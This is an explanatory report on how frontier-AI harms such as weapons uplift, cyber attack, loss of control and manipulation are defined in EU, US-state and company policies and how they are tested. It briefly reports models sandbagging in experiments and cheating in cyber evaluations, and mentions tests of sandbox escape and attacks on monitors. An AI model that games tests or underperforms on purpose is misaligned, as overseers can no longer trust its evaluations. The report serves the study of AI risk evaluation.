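# Named harms of frontier AI: how each is defined and tested, how the risks are scored, and how staged release is used to limit them

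## Frontier models, harms and tests: the basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at its time. General-purpose means that the same model can write software and answer chemistry questions, so its developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with it. Regulators and AI companies now mostly assess specific kinds of damage rather than "AI risk" as a whole, and they set tests for each. Examples include help with biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of human control over AI systems and harmful manipulation. A named harm is a kind of damage that a law or company policy singles out in this way. Laws and policies differ in which harms they list and how they word each one.

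Companies and governments base release decisions partly on these tests, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce. The report also describes current tests as unreliable, both on what models can do and on how they tend to behave. Separate terms for several things that people often group together as "dangerous AI" make it easier to see where a test can go wrong.

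### One case, from capability to harm

In a hypothetical case, a company releases a model. A man with no laboratory training wants to grow a dangerous virus but keeps failing at one step of the procedure. He describes the failure to the model and learns from its reply what to change, and his next attempt works.

Harm is the damage that results, in this case people becoming ill or dying. It has not happened yet, because the man still has to get through the other steps, find materials and equipment, and avoid attracting attention. Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. Here, the hazard is the model giving the explanation to a man who means to use it. Giving the same explanation to a biology student is ordinary teaching, so the hazard depends on the user and his circumstances as well as on the model. Risk is the probability of the harm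 combined with its severity, so a severe harm can carry a small risk if the conditions for it almost never occur together.

The model contributes a capability, meaning what it can do when testers push it to do its best. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates having a capability from displaying it on a given occasion. A model that can explain the laboratory step has that capability even if nobody asks. Propensity is what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for the harmful act. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct someone in building a biological weapon but refrains. Propensity matters little in the virus case, since the man asks outright and will rephrase until he gets an answer. It matters a great deal for loss of control, where the worry is that an AI agent (a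 model that acts through software tools with little supervision) will break into a computer while doing a harmless task.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Suppose 10 novices in 100 complete a task correctly with textbooks and a search engine, and 30 in 100 do so when they also have the model. The uplift is 20 percentage points. The word suggests an improvement, but a study may find none, and a model that gives confident bad advice could leave novices worse off. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label partly for this reason.

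Now suppose that an older model, which anyone can already download, gets 25 novices in 100 through the step. The new release then adds 5 percentage points, and this is the figure relevant to its marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. The choice of comparison matters because four successive releases that each add 5 points would raise the success rate from 10 in 100 to 30 in 100, though each increase would look small on its own.

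Safeguards, which are measures that stop or detect harmful use, also affect this calculation. They include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. If they stop nine in ten novices from using the new model, and those novices use the older one instead, then 25.5 in 100 get the step right (0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 30), and the release adds half a percentage point. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and that half point is the new model's share of it on this step.

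Making a weapon takes more than one step, however. If a procedure has five equally hard, independent steps and novices have a 10% chance of passing each, they complete it about once in 100,000 attempts. If a model raises that chance to 30% on every step, they complete it about once in 400 attempts, a 243-fold improvement. If it helps that much with only one step, the overall improvement is threefold. Real steps are neither equally hard nor independent, so these numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows why even a striking result on one step cannot substitute for an estimate of risk.

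### Who runs the tests

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models and decide whether to release them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests leading models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Its American counterpart, in the Department of Commerce, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives the risk reports that developers write under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary rulebook for general-purpose AI. Private evaluators include METR (Model Evaluation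 and Threat Research), a non-profit known for measuring the length of tasks that models can complete.

### The kinds of test

The quickest test is an exam, in which testers give a model prepared questions and grade its answers, largely by machine. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes two private question sets, one in chemistry and one in biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions and human specialists' scores for comparison. An exam gives a broad picture of what a model knows, but it cannot show that the man in the example could use the answers. The institute advises combining question sets with longer tasks or with trials. Other sets ask a model how it would behave in some situation. Their results are even weaker evidence of what would happen in practice, because a model may not act as it says it would.

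Simulated tasks for agents test more directly how a model acts. Testers give the model tools, such as a command line, and have it work in an artificial environment. In a cyber range, for instance, the model must complete a long sequence of actions to get through a network of computers that imitates a target. Such a task can show that a model is able to carry out many steps without help, but the environment is simpler than the real world. UK AISI warns that success in its tests of whether a model could copy itself onto other machines does not guarantee success in a real setting.

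Only a controlled trial with people measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model, usually with the internet as the alternative, and compare the two groups' results on the same task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues for measuring the person and the model together, since a fixed list of questions misses harms that build up over a long exchange. The weakness of these trials is that they only approximate the real harm. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they assign a harmless substitute, and volunteers may be less patient than an attacker with a strong motive and a year to work.

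Red-teaming, as applied to safeguards, tests only whether an attacker can get past them. Testers pose as attackers and look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model answer requests it should refuse. UK AISI records how much expert time it takes to find one. A working jailbreak proves that the safeguard can fail, although the model's answer may still be wrong, or useless to a novice. Finding no jailbreak proves much less because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, testers with limited access or resources often miss flaws.

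Once a model is in use, developers can monitor what people do with it. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* lists ways of doing so, including incident reports, analysis of usage logs, and searches of public forums and collections of known malware. This is the only evidence of what real users try to do with the model, but it arrives after the release it might have prevented, and it misses people who hide their activity well. Developers see least when a model is open-weight, because anyone can download its parameters and run it on a private machine. Monitoring also reveals little about the risk of rare catastrophes, because an event that happens once in a century will probably not occur in any given year.

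Analysts ask experts to estimate quantities that no test can measure, such as how many people would attempt an attack in the first place. In the Delphi method, a panel answers a series of questionnaires, and its members share their reasons and revise their estimates between rounds. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, call this method the gold standard for such estimates, but because it takes months of coordination, they test language models as a substitute for the panel. A panel's estimate is still considered opinion, and experts who share a mistaken assumption will agree on a mistaken number.

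### Elicitation, and why a low score is weaker evidence

Elicitation is the attempt to bring out a model's full capability in a test. (Risk analysts also use the word to mean questioning experts.) Testers can write better prompts, give the model tools, take the best of several answers, or add a scaffold, which is software that helps the model plan and revise its work. None of this retrains the model, but the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training.

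This is why passing a test is stronger evidence about a model's ability than failing it. If a model completes a task, there is at least one way to make it do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, been given a poor prompt, lacked a tool or been stopped too early. To rule out refusal, developers frequently give the US centre, CAISI, versions with reduced or no safeguards, as CAISI said in May 2026.

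The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* (2026) examines that last possibility. Most tests of agents limit the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI measured how results changed as it raised this limit. About 8% of the tasks in its cyber suite were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million. For the leading models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber task they could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that matter for dangerous work.

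If a model's score is still rising when it runs out of tokens, that score is a lower bound on the model's ability. A score that has levelled off is better evidence of a real limit. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model's score levelled off within the usual token allowance. A plateau rules out a shortage of tokens as the reason for a low score, but it doesn't rule out sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability in a test. Researchers have observed sandbagging in experiments.

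The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* calls for elicitation that matches the abilities of likely misusers, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A novice trying to make a virus will probably never write a scaffold, whereas a state's hacking unit would do so routinely. Matching the test to the novice makes sense for harms a novice might cause, but such a test goes out of date quickly because tokens get cheaper and other people's scaffolds spread. Under the code, under-elicitation is one of the uncertainties that a developer's safety margin has to cover.

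High scores also mislead. Test questions leak into training data, and multiple-choice formats let models find the right answer by shortcuts. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. I think a success is still stronger evidence about a model's abilities than a failure, though these problems narrow the difference. Testers who doubt a success can read the record of the run to see how the model got there, but the record of a failure doesn't show whether a better attempt would have worked.

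### Which tests go with which harms

The choice of test depends on what is uncertain about the harm. For weapons, the uncertainty is mostly about what a novice can do with good advice, so trials with people are important evidence. When an agent escapes control, there is no user whose performance testers could compare, so they use simulated tasks instead. Researchers have to measure manipulation by its effects on people. Each entry in the table below names a test in use for that harm. Where there is a dash, someone may still run such a test.

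| Named harm | Question sets | Simulated agent tasks | Controlled trials with people | Red-teaming of safeguards | Observation of deployed systems | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical and biological weapons | Laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | Design of DNA fragments | Laboratory work with and without a model | Jailbreaks for biological requests | Monitoring of requests | – |
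| Cyber attack | – | Hacking exercises and cyber ranges | – | Tests of cyber safeguards | Companies' analyses of attacks | Estimates of task length |
| Loss of control and automated AI research | Questionnaires on behaviour | Self-replication, sandbox escape, research tasks | – | Attacks on companies' internal monitors | Tracking of the tools agents use | Interviews with AI researchers |
| Harmful manipulation | – | – | Persuasion experiments | – | Surveys of users | – |
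| Fraud | Requests set in fraud scenarios | Simulated fraud | – | – | Recorded incidents | – |
| Sexual abuse imagery | – | – | – | – | Recorded incidents | – |

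## How laws and company policies define the harms

The EU has a code of practice for developers of advanced models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, and the large AI companies each have their own policy. All of these texts cover biological weapons, but they differ on manipulation, attacks that a person directs, and how large the damage must be to count.

### The EU's four risks and its open-ended search

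The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists four systemic risks that every signatory has to assess. The AI Act, the law behind the code, defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

The code's entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks covers both attacks and accidents. A model adds to the risk if it makes it significantly easier for malicious people to get started, or significantly increases the damage they could do, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. The entry on cyber offence follows the same pattern for large-scale, sophisticated attacks. Both entries cover help to beginners as well as experts, but neither gives a figure for "significantly".

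Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The entry lists no particular damage, so a developer has to assess the loss of control itself. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what people do or believe through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It must target large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so a model that persuades one pensioner to give up his savings isn't covered unless this happens on a large scale.

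Signatories must also search for other systemic risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, threats to democratic processes, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. Signatories list candidate risks, taking account of past incidents and information from the EU AI Office, and then decide which ones are systemic. Those that are get the same analysis as the four specified risks, including an estimate of the risk.

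The developer decides whether to include discrimination, and the legal test allows it to decide against doing so. A hiring tool that marks down older applicants does harm, but a much weaker model could do the same, so a developer can argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities. Developers also consider how quickly a risk could materialise, whether anyone could reverse the damage, and whether a few people could cause a great deal of it. These factors strengthen the case for including weapons and cyber attacks. Another factor is whether a risk grows with the model's reach, which strengthens the case for including discrimination by a very widely used model.

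### Catastrophic risk in three American states

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Under the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces (AGORA is an archive of AI legislation), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost. The harm has to come from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to do at least one of the following:

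- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statute requires both a minimum amount of damage and conduct by the model that is on the statute's list. If a model's bad medical advice killed 60 people, the deaths would exceed the minimum, but the case would fall outside the definition because bad advice is not on the list. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, mistakenly presents the two requirements as alternatives.

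The restriction to acts without meaningful human oversight greatly narrows which cyber attacks that part of the definition covers. If a criminal gang directs a model at every step and does $2 billion of damage, the attack falls outside it. The EU's entry on cyber offence covers the attack because the model enabled it and it was large, regardless of who directed the model.

SB 53 also excludes information that people could get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models. This is a version of marginal risk with an unusual baseline, since a developer can cite a textbook that contains the same answer but not a rival's model, even one that anyone can download. The rule prevents a series of releases in which each adds a little risk and is justified by the ones before it. It excludes lawful activity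 of the federal government as well, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model they found to create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act adopted "catastrophic risk" instead. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's figures, list of conduct and exclusions. It adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage.

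Illinois followed when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition "virtually identical" to those of the other two states, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text of the bill, sets the same minimum thresholds. The Illinois law and the amended New York act take effect on 1 January 2027. At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme.

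Each of the three laws applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, as the law defines it. None of the definitions is itself a ban on release. The definition also affects what a developer must report after something goes wrong, but the laws cover less severe incidents too. A "critical safety incident" includes a loss of control that injures a single person. It also includes a model deceiving its developer, outside a test built to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured.

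### What the companies track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks, tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria that a capability must meet to be tracked. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.

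OpenAI defines "severe" harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, a financial threshold more than a hundred times as high as California's. Unlike California, OpenAI uses its threshold to choose which capabilities to track, and then judges each model by what it can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) concluded, without needing evidence that the model Astra had caused any financial loss, that it had reached the "Critical" cyber level because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

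OpenAI places capabilities that may become dangerous but do not yet meet its criteria in separate Research Categories, for which it is developing tests. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. Most of what the EU code calls loss of control is therefore still a research topic in this framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, observes that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). A model with a strong tendency to escape control but modest hacking skills could therefore fail to trigger those safeguards.

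The same 2025 revision removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet legal requirements, including California's law and the EU code. It covers areas including the EU's four: cyber offence, CBRN risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Regulation appears to have led OpenAI to include manipulation again after its own criteria had left it out, at least in the document meant for regulators.

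The list may soon change again. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after Astra neared the critical cyber threshold. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company explained the rewrite by saying that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that dates largely from 2023.

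Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates known chemical and biological weapons from novel ones. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons, which could do far more damage and which more capable groups would be more likely to attempt. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no countermeasures. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its main framework in September 2025, whereas OpenAI leaves it out of its own.

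| | EU code | California, New York and Illinois | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Enabling attacks or accidents | Expert-level help with a weapon | Tracks biological and chemical; researches nuclear and radiological |
| Cyber attack | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Attacks without meaningful human oversight | Tracks |
| Loss of control | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Model evades its developer or user | Tracks self-improvement; researches autonomy, replication and sandbagging |
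| Manipulation | Distortion aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Only through listed crimes such as theft or extortion | Leaves to other company policies |
| Size of the damage | No figure | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion, in one incident | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Other harms | Developer searches for them | None | Must meet all five criteria |

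### Outcome, capability and actor

A law or policy can define a harm by its outcome, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anyone can understand such a definition, and a court can apply it after the event, but no laboratory can observe the outcome before a release. Defining the harm by capability, as OpenAI does for cyber attack, gives testers something to measure in advance, but leaves open whether anybody would use the capability and how much damage would follow. A definition can also specify who gets help, as CB-1 does with people who have only basic training. Researchers can recruit such people for a trial of uplift, but someone has to decide who counts as a novice and whether novices are the people to worry about.

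Most of the texts mix these approaches. For example, SB 53 combines an outcome with a capability, and the EU code combines a capability with an actor whenever it refers to lower barriers for malicious people. The choice of approach makes a practical difference in borderline cases.

Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making a known toxin from 1% to 3%. Definitions by actor fit this case well. CB-1 covers it in principle, as does OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry, which also concerns novices and known threats. But the chance has tripled while rising by only two percentage points, and a developer cannot tell from words like "significantly" which of those figures to use. California's definition is less certain to cover the case. A toxin does not spread from person to person, so a small batch might harm fewer than 50 people. The exclusion for public information would apply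 if the model only repeated a published recipe, but it might not apply if the model worked out why the novice's own batch had failed, because no textbook contains that diagnosis.

Suppose that a model, acting alone, carries out a cyber attack that does $900 million of damage and injures nobody. The damage is below the threshold in all three states. In New York, a further $200 million fall in the victim's share price would not count toward it. The threshold matters less before release, because the statutes define a risk, and a model that can do $900 million of damage can very probably do $1.1 billion against a slightly larger target. A developer could hardly leave that risk out of an assessment because the likeliest attack falls just short. The threshold matters much more after an attack, when it can decide whether the developer has a reportable incident. The EU code has no such cutoff, and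 OpenAI's "Critical" level depends on what the model can do, regardless of how much damage it causes.

Small frauds are harder for the outcome approach to cover. If fraudsters use a model to take $3,000 from each of 500,000 people, the victims lose $1.5 billion. That is well over California's floor, but the loss has to come from a single incident, and SB 53 does not define "incident". A campaign run by one AI agent might count as a single incident, but separate frauds by thousands of unconnected criminals using the same model would not. The clause on theft would also not apply if the criminals supervised the model's work.

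MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft of California's law that counted damage from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that the same draft set the casualty threshold at 100 people and covered damage to rights in money as well as property. The final law halved that threshold, which brought in smaller disasters, and dropped the wording that would have helped to add up small losses.

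Under the EU code, the frauds could count as harmful manipulation if they targeted a large population. Otherwise, a developer might find them through the code's open-ended search for risks, which covers economic security. OpenAI's criteria probably exclude them, since fraud is an old crime and its losses build up gradually.

### The dispute over short lists

The best argument for a short list is that developers can test what is on it. OpenAI lists a harm only if it can be measured. Under the EU code, a developer writes scenarios for every systemic risk, runs model tests, works out how the harm could come about, estimates the risk and monitors the model after release. The test teams need specialist knowledge, shown for example by a doctorate or three years' work in the relevant field. A company that had to do all this for thirty harms would probably do much of it badly.

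Short lists of harms are also easier to enforce. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own published framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The framework has to be specific enough to show when the developer has broken it, because a developer that promises to consider effects on society as a whole can nearly always claim to have done so.

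Critics object that these lists leave out diffuse harms, which do a little damage to each of many people. Suppose employers use a model to screen job applications, and it lowers one group's chance of an interview by 2 percentage points. If that group submits 10 million applications, it loses 200,000 interviews. The state laws do not cover this harm because nobody is injured, no property is lost and there is no single incident. Job losses from automation could be larger still and would fall outside the definitions for the same reasons. Selecting harms for measurability could also favour those with good tests and leave out serious ones without them.

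Defenders can reply that other laws are better suited to such harms. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, describes state proposals on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. MultiState contrasts the RAISE Act with the many bills on algorithmic discrimination, which place duties on any organisation that uses AI tools. This division makes some sense, because whether a hiring tool discriminates depends partly on how the employer uses it. But an employer cannot inspect how the developer trained the model, and one developer can correct a fault that would otherwise recur in thousands of companies. Many of these measures were also still bills and had not become law.

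The lists of harms can also grow. OpenAI's Research Categories cover capabilities that may later be added to its main list, and New York's regulator can recommend changes to the law in its annual reports from 2028. California's yearly review is narrower, covering the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The statute does not require a review of the definition of "catastrophic risk".

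The objection is stronger for discrimination than for job loss. Researchers can already test for discrimination by submitting applications that differ only in the applicant's name, so a lack of tests doesn't justify leaving it out. Those who defend the omission have to argue that the other laws are adequate, or that discrimination is less severe than a mass-casualty attack. Job loss depends on what employers do over many years and on what new work appears, which no test of a model before release could measure. Unlike with an epidemic, governments can respond after the effects begin to show, using taxes, benefits and retraining.

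## Help with chemical and biological weapons

A model contributes to this harm when it helps someone get further towards making or using a weapon than they would have without it. Developers and governments therefore try to measure this extra help, called uplift. Its size depends on the user, what they want to make and which kind of AI they use. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit on long-term risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that neither "AI bio" nor biorisk is "one thing".

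### Different users, agents and tools

Biological attacks are very rare, partly because the few people who want to commit one seldom have the training. A model that made up for missing training would increase the number of capable attackers. A model might also save an expert months of work or make a harder project possible.

A model could raise the risk of an attack by helping many novices slightly or a few experts substantially. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives each of 10,000 malicious novices an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks rises by one, just as it would if the model gave each of ten malicious experts an extra 1-in-10 chance. No trial of practical size could detect a change as small as the one in each novice's chance.

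Most trials recruit novices. This may miss the people AI helps most, because users with university-level biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

Testing also depends on whether the agent is known or novel. Testers can compare a model's advice about a known virus or toxin with an established procedure. No such procedure exists for a novel agent, and testers can't responsibly make the agent to see whether the design works. Anthropic's separate CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds follow this division, but nearly all the published tests concern known agents or harmless substitutes for them.

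General models also differ from biological design tools, which are specialised models trained on data such as genetic sequences or molecular structures. A design tool outputs the sequence or molecule itself, whereas a general model gives advice that a person has to carry out, so testing a chatbot's laboratory advice reveals very little about design tools. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work by Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which 16 AI-composed genomes became working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The article adds that a relatively lightweight model can do such design work, so a design tool could fall far below the 10^26 computing operations at which the three American state laws begin to apply. UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) points out that many of these tools are openly released.

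### Exams in virology

The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio developed with several research partners. It covers the practical knowledge virologists use to work out why an experiment has failed, and many questions include laboratory images. The questions leave out explicitly hazardous material.

About three dozen expert virologists answered questions in their own specialities with internet access and averaged 22.1%, according to eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns*. In the same 2025 study, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%.

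Scores have risen since. By May 2026 the latest models were scoring 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for that OpenAI model.

The expert average is only 22% partly because the researchers deliberately chose difficult questions. The format can also lower scores. Some of SecureBio's questions count as correct only if the person or model selects every right answer. If such a question has six statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 78% of the time, she gets the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.78^6). A model that judges each statement correctly 90.5% of the time gets about 55% of the questions right. On these assumptions the model is clearly better, but the gap in accuracy per statement is much smaller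 than the gap in headline scores.

Versions of the exam also differ. Press accounts give it 322 questions, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) counts 279 and leaves out the 172 that need images. Experts scored 21.1% on the remaining 107. The developers of Beam, a new model, place it among the best performers on that subset, but they warn against reading the result as a score on the full exam, which was also meant to test the ability to read images of failed experiments.

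Refusals cause a different problem because they can lower a model's score. On two related exams, SecureBio found that some models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. It therefore also tests "railfree" versions of models, which have no system-level guardrails and no learned tendency to refuse.

The UK AI Security Institute's private exams had similar results. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology questions, and by late 2025 the best model scored about 60% higher in relative terms, or roughly 61%. In chemistry, experts scored 48%, and models were improving quickly. The widest gap was in troubleshooting, where experts scored 44% and the most advanced systems scored a little over 80%. The institute's staff use language models to grade the troubleshooting answers and say that checking those graders is still a priority.

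Exams don't test whether a model can carry a task through to the end. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models as agents that use software to complete biology tasks. Leading models matched or exceeded experts. One OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, wrote and ran a protocol that joined pieces of DNA on a laboratory robot. This matters for the argument about hands-on skill because a novice using a robot would need less manual skill, although someone would still need access to the robot.

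Models seem to have improved quickly at the digital part of such work. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that models could find the genetic sequences they needed but struggled to assemble a complete design. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, every model tested beat the median expert on all three tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 designed DNA fragments perfectly in every run. The two evaluations did not use identical tasks, so the difference between their results is not a direct measure of progress.

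### Plans that novices write with a model

Researchers get closer to measuring the real harm when they test what people can do with a model's help. UK AISI had non-experts write protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for viral recovery, the process of recreating a virus from genetic material. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

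Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* described this as making success almost five times more likely. That is accurate only when success is rare, because the 4.7 figure compares odds (the ratio of successes to failures), not probabilities. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 34% in the other group, or 3.4 times the probability. If 40% of the internet group had succeeded, it would mean about 76%, or 1.9 times the probability.

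UK AISI scores protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. To check whether instructions with high scores would work, it tested some AI-written protocols in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle real cells and chemicals. These tests make the scoring more credible, but they don't show whether the novices could have followed their own protocols.

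Researchers at Scale AI studied 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the assisted novices scored 28%, above the experts' average but well below the 43.8% that o3, one of the models in the study, had scored alone. The novices did not get the full benefit of the models, perhaps because they asked poor questions or rejected good advice.

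These effects are large, but earlier, in 2024, researchers found no significant uplift when they compared 15 teams planning an attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes that comparison and reports a far larger trial, in which 527 teams played attackers and 67 experts graded their work without knowing which group it came from. Overall uplift stayed below the paper's threshold of concern, though uplift for radiological weapons was slightly above it. Biological weapons gave the least cause for concern.

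A fourfold gain in accuracy is consistent with a result below a threshold, because a novice who starts with a hopeless plan can improve a great deal and still have a poor one. The two studies also used different tasks, so neither refutes the other.

The 2026 trial is unusual in covering chemical weapons, since most human studies concern biology. A virus can spread on its own after release, whereas the damage from a chemical depends heavily on how much of it someone makes and delivers. Evidence that a model helps a novice grow cells therefore doesn't show that it helps with chemical weapons, and no published laboratory trial has tested a comparable task in chemistry.

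### The 2025 laboratory trial

Models' high scores on virology tests led researchers to run a trial of whether novices could use a model to do laboratory work otherwise beyond them, as one of those researchers recounts for METR (2026). Two earlier laboratory studies were small. An Anthropic study with eight people found no evidence of uplift. In a pilot with five people in each group, results leaned towards the AI group, but the pilot was too small to be conclusive.

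Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 got the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

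Together, the five tasks imitated the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a substitute. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main outcome as completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

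Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to the models multiplying it by 2.6.

The AI group tended to do better on the individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was statistically significant. One such result could occur by chance, since there were several tasks and two ways of counting participants. But the AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked,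 and it finished the cell culture task about six days sooner.

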